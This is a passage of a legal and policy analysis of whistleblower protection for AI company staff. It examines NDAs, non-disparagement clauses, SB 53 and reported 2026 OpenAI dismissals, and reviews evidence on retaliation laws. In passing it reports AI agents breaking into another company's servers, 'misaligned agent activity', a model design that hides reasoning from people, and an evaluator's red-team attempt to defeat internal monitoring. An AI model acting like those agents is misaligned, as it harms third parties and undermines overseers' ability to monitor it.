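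| British Employment Rights Act, section 43J | A term is void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure | Disclosures to an employer, lawyer or prescribed person, and to others on stricter conditions |

Congress is better placed than California to deal with arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements.

Apart from the SEC's rule, all of these limits apply only to disclosures that the law already protects. If the law does not protect a warning in a newspaper, a ban on waiving whistleblower rights does not help the person who wrote it. Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers against protecting public disclosure because it would be "unprecedented in the US", although both also signed the Gitau analysis, which recommends such protection. "Unprecedented" is too strong, because federal employees already have some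 protection when they go to the press, as Teresa Chambers did. Extending protection to private employees would still be a major change.

### Why a void clause can still silence people

A contract does not indicate which of its terms are void. An employee whose contract forbids her to disclose "any confidential information" has to know that a statute overrides those words, that the statute covers her disclosure, and that a judge would agree. LawAI thinks that, because of this uncertainty, even an unenforceable NDA can have a significant effect. Employees who stay silent because they wrongly think the law doesn't protect them never appear in a court case, so nobody corrects them.

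Even a former employee who would win a lawsuit might first have to pay two years of legal bills, while the company pays its lawyers out of revenue. She also has to consider what the next employer will think when it finds the case. A company can create these fears with one letter, whether or not it intends to sue.

A company has to go to court and prove a breach to enforce an NDA, but it can punish an employee who holds shares without suing her. It may only have to cancel the shares or leave her out of the next share sale. She then has to bring the case, perhaps in private arbitration, and prove why the company did it. It is also legally uncertain what she could recover. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not "wages", which makes it harder to argue that losing them is the same as losing pay.

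As drafted, the federal bill stops an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who has already made a protected disclosure. Because the agreement itself can deter people from speaking, Gitau and colleagues want the bill to also prohibit employers from maintaining any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that a person could reasonably read as restricting protected activity. This follows Rule 21F-17 and would make the company responsible for drafting clearly, since it has lawyers to do so. But an employer could fairly ask how a reasonable person would read an ordinary NDA, and a standard whistleblowing exception approved by a regulator would answer that better than case-by-case litigation.

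### A general warning, clause by clause

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a frontier developer in San Francisco. She holds vested shares that she cannot yet sell. She signed a broad NDA and an arbitration agreement when she joined. When she left, she also signed a non-disparagement clause that she must keep secret. She wants to publish an essay arguing that the company releases models faster than anyone can test them. The essay relies on published release dates and her opinion, and gives no test results.

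The NDA is probably the smallest problem. Her opinion is not the company's information, and the dates are public. The company might argue that readers will take the essay as a hint about what she saw at work, but it would struggle to identify a secret she revealed or a loss that resulted. Her risk would increase if she added even one detail from inside the company, such as the number of days her team had for its last test. That may not be a trade secret, but a broad NDA could cover it.

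The non-disparagement clause forbids her from publishing the essay, even though it is true and reveals no secrets. No California whistleblower statute clearly overrides the clause, because SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to officials and within the company, not essays. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, generally prohibits separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. She might be able to use it if the company had broken its published safety framework, but fast releases are lawful. Otherwise she would have to persuade a judge that enforcing the clause would violate public policy, and she could not know how the judge would rule before she published.

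If an employee's contract forbids her from revealing that it exists, she would breach it by telling readers why she wrote a milder essay. They may conclude that she has only mild concerns.

Whether an employee who speaks out can keep her shares depends on the company's documents. If they allow cancellation for disparagement, she could lose shares worth several years' income for publishing an essay. An express promise not to cancel shares, like OpenAI's, would give her a strong argument against losing them. But unless the promise also covers share sales, it may not stop the company from excluding her from the next one. The company could give no reason, or a plausible one, and she might be left with shares she could not sell to pay rent or a lawyer.

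If she challenged the exclusion, a private arbitrator would probably hear the case under the arbitration agreement, and other former staff might never learn that the company had excluded her. The federal bill would free her from arbitration only for claims under the bill, which does not cover public warnings.

The same essay might not be safe in Europe. In London, section 43J would void the non-disparagement clause only if the essay were a protected disclosure, and British courts require a disclosure to convey facts, not just an opinion or a general allegation. In Paris, she would need to meet the conditions for going public, which are easier to satisfy with evidence of a specific danger. A detailed leak can therefore have more protection than a harmless general warning. But the more facts she includes, the more likely she is to break the NDA if her claim to whistleblower protection fails.

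In California, the employee has a safer option if she also has evidence of a catastrophic risk. She can send it to the Attorney General, and no contract can stop her. But an official cannot do much with the opinion that an industry is moving too fast. That opinion is for the public to judge, and her contract stops her from sharing it with them.

### The employers' reply

Employers answer that these terms are standard and leave staff free to report to the authorities. Non-disparagement clauses are indeed common in severance agreements. A company that pays someone to leave understandably wants the quarrel to end, and the employee may want the same promise in return. She also gets money she was not otherwise owed, and she can turn down the agreement.

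That argument does not cover vested shares, which the employee has already earned. A company that threatens to cancel them is demanding her silence in exchange for something she already owns. Vox noted that OpenAI's type of agreement was unusual, and McCandlish wrote that tying non-disparagement to vested equity would be "highly unusual".

A better defence, at least of NDAs, is that they can preserve the right to report to authorities. An agreement that clearly lets staff contact any agency, without notifying the company or giving up a reward, still protects the company's secrets from competitors and the press. But the exception has to work in practice, and Foot Locker's agreement broke the SEC's rule despite containing one. The exception is also less useful to AI staff than to accountants, because regulators can punish the fraud an accountant reports, while an AI researcher may find a danger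 that no agency can act on.

According to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could get out. Whatever its merits for NDAs, that argument cannot justify a ban on criticism that reveals no secret. A company that fears false accusations can still sue for defamation, where truth would be a defence. It could also keep the non-disparagement clause for personal quarrels and exempt safety concerns, as Anthropic promised to do in 2024.

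## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, tested against each approach

An American company that suspects an employee of breaking its confidentiality rules can usually dismiss them without first proving a breach in court. On or shortly before 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

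### Two accounts

The dispute began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

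METR published its findings at the end of August. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been sending Greenblatt disappearing messages. OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks, since the authorities had arrested one of its engineers a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

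OpenAI announced on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had broken (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

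The researchers had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees the day before. Each has also described the reason for their dismissal.

| | Reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally and not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing materials |
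| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake |

All three deny leaking to The Information and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

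Both sides agree that the three researchers made valuable contributions to safety and that people should remain able to monitor advanced models. They disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and why OpenAI dismissed them. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as confidential. Balesni removed the details he thought sensitive, but an NDA can cover much more, so he and OpenAI could sincerely describe the same document differently. The researchers also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". If so, some of the rules may have been less clear than OpenAI's statement suggests.

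The press reports from October do not establish what the messages said, when the researchers sent them, or what the written policies allowed. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean anything from a general description to details a competitor would pay for.

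### The questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) counts eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

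Full answers to the letter would supply most of the facts needed to apply the legal tests. The signatories cannot compel OpenAI to answer because they belong to the minority party. When Democrats take control of the House in January, their committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

California's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission had already begun inquiries into OpenAI by early October. According to Nolan, the inquiries concern safety incidents and practices, not the dismissals.

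### Under the Guja criteria

The European Court of Human Rights' six criteria can serve only as a model here.

**Channel.** METR is not a superior, a competent authority or the press. Because OpenAI had invited it in, a judge might treat a message to METR as part of OpenAI's internal process if it stayed within the agreed subject. Redwood Research describes that subject as the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, with everything else out of scope. That would probably cover a message about the attack but probably not details of Astra's design. It also matters whether Greenblatt received the messages as METR's contractor or as a researcher with his own interest in the subject.

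If the messages went beyond the agreed subject, the researchers would need to explain why they had not relied on internal channels. The House letter contains some evidence that those channels worked badly. Citing The New York Times, it describes two employees who warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. But the researchers say in their own letter that board members and executives supported Balesni's work on monitoring, so it would be hard for him to argue that nobody inside would listen.

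**Public interest.** OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers, so it can hardly argue that monitoring them is a private matter. In the week of the dismissals, it also announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". But Nolan cautions that what the three allegedly shared may have been unrelated to these incidents. Even if it concerned monitoring, it is lawful to choose a less transparent design, and the Court gives less weight to information about lawful conduct. The messages would show whether the three described a danger or an ordinary technical question.

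Assessing detriment under these criteria requires evidence that OpenAI has not published. A design that improves a model's performance is commercially valuable, and the harm would be serious if a rival obtained it. The harm would be much smaller if one outside expert received a general description and kept it confidential. OpenAI could point out that any outside copy adds risk, even with a careful recipient. METR disclosed two of its own security incidents in August, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

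**Authenticity and good faith.** Neither side has suggested that the information was false or that anyone sold it. OpenAI might cite the disappearing messages as a sign of concealment, but many people use that setting for ordinary privacy. A court would want to know whether OpenAI's policies forbade it for work and whether the researchers had turned it on specifically for these chats.

**Severity of the sanction.** Dismissal is a severe sanction, and the way it is carried out can further deter colleagues. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. A judge would also ask whether the researchers received notice or severance pay and what happened to their shares.

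The Court would need to know what the messages said to weigh these criteria properly, because their content affects the assessment of the channel, the public interest and the harm. That would put pressure on OpenAI to explain the dismissals, because the Court expects relevant and sufficient reasons for a penalty on speech. "Breach of trust" is a conclusion, and the Court would probably not be satisfied if a national court accepted it without examining what the three had done.

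### Under the Tshwane Principles

The Tshwane Principles can also apply only by analogy. The obvious protected category is danger to public health and safety. A researcher could argue that if people cannot follow a model's reasoning, they may not notice when it is about to do something dangerous. OpenAI could answer that this describes a weaker safeguard, not a danger. The researcher probably has the better argument, since the information only has to "tend to show" that a danger is likely. But that argument works only if the messages concerned such a risk. A discussion of how to design an experiment would fit none of the eleven categories.

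METR does not qualify as an oversight body. It is independent of OpenAI, but Principle 39 also requires the power to demand documents and testimony. METR had six days to examine what OpenAI agreed to show it, and OpenAI could redact the published report. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about this investigation, but an oversight body must be able to investigate without the company's permission.

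The researchers would then have to meet the conditions for a public disclosure, which seems odd for a private message to one expert. They might argue that there was no suitable body to report to, since the United States has no general AI regulator. OpenAI could reply that California's Attorney General accepts reports of catastrophic risk from AI staff.

Principle 43, the public-interest defence, suits their case better. A court would consider how much they disclosed and whether they tried to follow the procedures. Balesni says he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed, which would favour him on both. Comparing the documents he shared with the originals would show whether he removed enough. Sending information to one person usually does less harm than publishing it. Urgency is the weakest factor, since none of the accounts explains why the information could not wait.

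Opening an email is not a disclosure, so the Principles would not protect Wang if OpenAI dismissed her only for that. If she had also made a protected disclosure, OpenAI would have to prove that it dismissed her because of the email, not the disclosure.

### Under California law

Korbak and Balesni are almost certainly among the risk staff SB 53 covers, since they investigated a safety incident. Wang, as a program manager on the safety team, may also qualify, depending on what she managed.

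The choice of recipient is a much bigger obstacle, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists private evaluators among the permitted recipients. Charlie Bullock, now a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote after the dismissals that no law he knew of protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. He added that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected, though he had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

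The content of the messages hardly matters for this part of the case, because even an accurate warning of a catastrophe would be unprotected if the researcher sent it only to METR.

Evidence that OpenAI had authorised Korbak's conversations with METR would support his defence that he broke no policy, but it would also make those conversations look less like whistleblowing. He would have been doing his job, which does not by itself protect him from dismissal.

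The three might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. If one of them told a manager that a less transparent design created a catastrophic risk, or broke OpenAI's published safety framework, SB 53 could protect that report. If the researcher showed that the report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for how they handled information. Emails and meeting notes from before the investigation would matter more to this claim than the Signal chats.

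CNBC reported that all three had also posted on X in September, either urging companies to pace their development of advanced AI or highlighting safety concerns. SB 53 does not protect public posts, so OpenAI would have a complete defense under that law if it proved that it dismissed them only because of the posts. OpenAI has not given that reason and denies dismissing anyone for speaking out.

### Should evaluators be permitted recipients?

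Private evaluators now do much of the outside checking of advanced models. Between September and early November 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report. It also reported that a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new weaknesses. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not protect an employee who tells one of those third parties that the company has given it misleading data.

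This gap matters because an evaluator with six days on site depends on staff to tell it which records to ask for. If employees think a frank answer could get them fired, they will say only what their managers have approved, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and METR's report on the company's monitoring came out two weeks later. Neither event shows how freely employees will talk to the next team.

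There are good reasons to leave evaluators off the list. Officials usually have a legal duty to protect secrets and some power to act on a report, but evaluators have these only if a contract provides them. Anyone can also start an organisation and call it an evaluator. METR and its competitors depend on companies for continued access, which could make them reluctant to use information a company did not want them to have. A law that protected disclosures to any safety group would also make it hard for a company to control its most valuable designs.

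A narrower rule could meet most of these objections. A government could name the recipients it trusts, as Britain does with its list of prescribed persons, and include an evaluator that met set standards of security and independence. Protection could also be limited to the subject the evaluator has come to examine. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive offers another route by letting a company have a third party run its internal reporting channel. Without such an arrangement, the Directive does not clearly cover a private message to an evaluator, since the evaluator is not an authority and the message is not public.

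Companies could act sooner by writing the permission into their contracts with evaluators. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for something similar, a way to raise concerns with a suitable independent organisation. Written permission would have helped in the OpenAI case whichever side is right, because Korbak and Balesni would have known what they could send and OpenAI would have had a specific rule to cite. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

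### The January dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

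She raised her objections inside the company, so the dispute is mainly about why OpenAI dismissed her, not whom she told. The timing is some evidence of retaliation, but an employee who has raised a concern can also commit misconduct, and the company must be able to act on it. A court would want to know whether her colleague complained before or after she objected to the launch, who investigated the complaint, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing.

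Under SB 53's rule, the short time between her objection and her dismissal might be enough to shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. But she would first need a statute that covered her objection. Erotic content is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Section 1102.5 would help only if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. If no statute applied, OpenAI would not have to prove its reason for dismissing her.

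### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon has also testified.

Anthropic did not dismiss Coxon, so nobody has to establish the reason for a dismissal. The main legal risk for someone in this position comes from contracts that still bind them after they leave. Anthropic's 2024 promise on non-disparagement clauses covers general safety warnings like Coxon's, but an NDA could still apply to evidence from inside the company. If it passed, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a former employee who gave Congress such evidence of a substantial and specific danger, but not one who gave it to a newspaper.

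An employee who resigns before disclosing a concern cannot be dismissed for it, but loses their salary, any unvested shares and access to new test results. Korbak and Balesni were still helping to investigate a real incident when OpenAI began to question them. An employee in that position can report things that someone who has already left will never see.

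## Does legal protection work? Evidence on retaliation and deterrence

Legislators hope that whistleblower laws will deter AI companies from punishing employees who report safety concerns, and will make employees less afraid to speak up. Most of the evidence on whether such laws work comes from other industries and from laboratory experiments.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, the researchers used interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including the whistleblower's job, motives and first report.

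Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, depending on whether none or all of the unclear cases are counted as retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 percent. At least four people received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent, including Erin Brockovich, who had never worked for the company she exposed.

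Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. The share who started internally may be lower than in the studies behind the Whistleblower Directive because whistleblowers seldom become famous when managers fix the problem quietly.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 26 (87 percent) had a moral motive and at least 10 (a third) had a grudge, so at least six had both. The European Court of Human Rights could have counted the grudge against them, but it would not have mattered under the Tshwane Principles.

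Four people, or 13 percent, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think this low figure mostly reflects how they chose the cases, because an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become well known. They admit the sample is small, favours famous people and includes only reports that had some effect. The retaliation rate may also be an overestimate, since some whistleblowers become famous because their employers punished them.

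The study gives a good idea of what can happen to someone who speaks out, but it cannot show whether the law changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no matching group of employees who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. It also does not compare workplaces with and without legal protection.

### States that banned retaliatory firing

In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied the rule in American state courts against dismissals that violate public policy. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990, so the researchers could compare changes in injury rates in states that had just adopted the rule with changes elsewhere.

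The researchers measured injuries by counting the inspections that followed serious accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, must inspect after a death or an accident that hospitalizes several workers. Injuries fell by 11 to 13 percent after a state adopted the rule. Most of the drop came within a year, and it lasted at least five years. Separate records of workplace deaths showed similar results. Inspectors also found fewer or less serious safety violations outside construction.

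Johnson and colleagues suggest that employers took more care because they could no longer stop workers from complaining by threatening to fire them. If so, protection can make a workplace safer even when nobody files a report. An AI company might likewise test a model more thoroughly if it knew it could not fire the engineer who found a problem.

State whistleblower statutes had a weaker effect. Injuries fell by about 8 percent in the simplest comparison, but this result was less reliable when the researchers changed their assumptions. The few statutes that allowed punitive damages, which courts award to punish the employer on top of compensating the worker, worked better.

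The court-made rule also protected people who claimed compensation for their own injuries, so whistleblowing may account for only part of the improvement. Legal protection may also put less pressure on AI companies than on factory owners. A factory owner soon notices an increase in injuries, but an AI company might release a dangerous model and see no harm for years.

Other research supports the idea that people report more when they have less to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Such benefits would probably make little difference to AI staff, who could lose shares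 worth far more.

Protection against lawsuits may also matter. Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, examined state laws against suits that companies bring to silence critics. They compared the same firm's sites in different states. Injuries fell at the sites in states that adopted such laws, and fell further where the laws were stronger.

### More reports, both true and false

In a laboratory, researchers can count wrongdoing that nobody discovers, which they can rarely do elsewhere. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports an experiment with 648 people, most of them students. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could earn more by breaking a rule, which would harm the bystander. The employee knew whether this had happened and chose whether to report it. The prosecutor saw only whether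 there was a report and decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

In one version of the experiment, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report. About half of the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them, so they had a reason to file a false report to keep their jobs.

| | Without protection | With protection |
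|---|---|---|
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

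Protection encouraged people to report, but prosecutors trusted the reports less, and detection did not improve. Employers broke the rule about as often as before.

The false reports explain only part of the prosecutors' reaction. In another version of the experiment, employees kept their jobs only if an investigation confirmed what they had reported. False reports became much rarer, and a report was slightly more likely to be true than it had been without any protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79 percent of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend such a rule, because a real whistleblower could wait years for confirmation. The rule would also leave an engineer unprotected if their belief was reasonable but wrong.

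The experiment probably exaggerates the number of false reports. Lying did not damage anyone's reputation, and every report automatically counted as reasonable. The prosecutors also had less information than a real agency, which can read an engineer's test results and ask her questions. The findings support giving the agency competent staff more than they support withholding protection. But they suggest that a law could produce more reports without making anyone safer.

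### How often do retaliation claims succeed?

*Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021) looked for retaliation cases in 37 countries with national whistleblower laws. In the countries with at least 30 cases, just under 13 percent of whistleblowers won a formal final decision. In many of the others, people hardly used the law.

The study also scored the text of laws against 20 best practices. The European Union's directive, American law and Australian law each met 16, the highest score. But the study came out before the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, so it could not measure how well people did under it. It covered only one year of British and American decisions because there were so many.

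A low success rate does not necessarily mean that courts treat whistleblowers unfairly. Employers have a reason to settle the strongest claims before a final decision, and some of the remaining claims will be weak.

In the United States, OSHA handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes, none of which is specific to AI. Of the 3,649 cases it completed in the 2023 fiscal year, 23 ended in a finding for the worker and 868 in a settlement, so about 24 percent had what the agency calls a positive outcome. The figures do not include the size of the settlements, so a worker who got her job back and one who accepted a few weeks' pay could both count as positive outcomes.

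### What must an employee prove?

Suppose the engineer reports her biological results to a federal agency, and the law protects the report. Ten days later, the company fires her for copying a work file onto her own laptop, which she admits doing. Her manager had written to a colleague, "First she goes to the government, and now this."

If she had to prove that retaliation was the company's real motive, she would probably lose. The message suggests that the manager was annoyed, but the company has a plausible explanation, and only the people who made the decision know how much her report influenced it.

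Under SB 53, she would only have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the message and the timing would probably be enough. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the copied file alone. It could point to other people it had dismissed for the same thing, but if it had only warned them, she would probably win. If the evidence is unclear, she wins under SB 53 but would lose under the motive rule.

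In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower who sues under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law, must prove that their report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer intended to retaliate.

Timing and unequal treatment are often the best evidence of retaliation. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* describes a worker who tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later, the employer refuses to let her swap shifts, though it lets everyone else swap. OSHA infers that the employer refused because of her call.

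Ganz and Koch would also presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure. This would help the engineer, but it would also give an employee who expected to be fired a reason to report something first, like the less productive employees in the experiment. A company could answer such a claim with records of poor work from before the report. When a company alleges misconduct, as in the dispute over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, the result can depend on whether such records exist.

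It is hard to measure how much an easier burden of proof helps. Workers who complain to OSHA that they were punished for raising workplace safety concerns generally have to show that their employer would not have punished them otherwise. Workers who bring Sarbanes-Oxley cases have an easier burden. Yet from 2018 to 2023, about 27 percent of the workplace safety cases ended in a merit finding or a settlement, compared with 21 percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

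These percentages do not show that the easier rule fails, because fraud and safety complaints differ in the evidence available and in what employers will pay to settle. Sarbanes-Oxley also lets employees take a delayed case to federal court. OSHA's figures omit the results of the 89 cases, out of 803, that left the agency this way, but excluding those cases raises the success rate only to 23 percent.

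### Should whistleblowers receive a reward?

Even an employee who wins her case may get back only what she lost. A reward could make speaking out worth the risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They recommend a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage, because AI employees risk such well-paid careers.

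Beri and Baker's own cases provide little evidence on whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them one. Experiments provide better evidence. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found that rewards made people significantly more likely to report. In that experiment, payment did little to weaken people's other reasons for speaking, such as a wish for social approval, although this is a common worry. Beri and Baker describe the wider evidence on moral motives as conflicting.

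Rewards may also attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the awards were probably for tips from earlier years, but the figures give an idea of how much sorting the agency has to do. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage if the agency rejects them. A well-staffed agency can do that, but they also cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. An AI office would need staff who could tell a serious test result from a misunderstood one, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

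A more basic problem for AI safety is that an employee promised a share of the penalty gets nothing if there is no penalty. The engineer's company can lawfully release its model, so her warning would earn her no reward even if it prevented a disaster. Rewards might also encourage an employee to wait until after release to report a problem, because a company that fixes it earlier may never have to pay a fine. A government could instead offer a fixed sum for information that its experts confirmed. It would then have to decide how dangerous a lawful model must be for a warning about it to qualify, and the engineer and her manager already disagree about that.

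Rewards can be too small even when a company has broken the law. SB 53 limits the civil penalty to $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty would be at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, well below a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. That much might help an employee pay a lawyer, but it would not make up for losing her career.

### Clear rules and strong penalties

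None of these studies compares a system that fixes the conditions of protection in advance with one that weighs each disclosure afterwards. The research on American states comes closest, and there the public policy rule, which judges developed, did better than the statutes. American courts applying that rule ask whether the reason for the dismissal was unlawful. They do not generally weigh the value of a disclosure against the harm to the employer, as the European Court of Human Rights does, so the rule's better results are not evidence for that court's method.

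Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to penalties and describe the court-made rule as clear and uniform, but LawAI warns that employees often cannot predict how a court will apply it. Both could be right, because a company may fear large damages even if neither side can predict the verdict. Clear rules will do little to deter a company that can easily afford to break them. Ganz and Koch therefore want fines proportional to revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate.

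Fixed conditions for protection are more likely to encourage employees to speak than a later balancing of interests by a court. The studies of unemployment benefits and the laboratory experiment both found that people reported more when they had less to lose. An engineer who cannot tell whether a court will protect her has to allow for losing her job and her shares, so she is probably less likely to report. This is an inference, because the participants in the experiment knew whether they had protection. The studies also do not separate warnings about dangers that break no law from reports of violations, so they cannot show how many more AI employees would speak if the law covered both.

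People also stay silent because they doubt that anyone would act on a report. This doubt was a deterrent in at least 40 percent of the 30 cases, almost as many as fear of retaliation, although everyone in those cases spoke up anyway. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblower programmes or are unsure whether officials will investigate. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, one AI employee likewise said they knew of no government channel. Ganz and Koch would require AI companies to tell staff about their rights, through workplace notices or an annual letter that each employee acknowledges. They would also have agencies regularly publish how many reports of retaliation they receive, how long the cases take and how they end.
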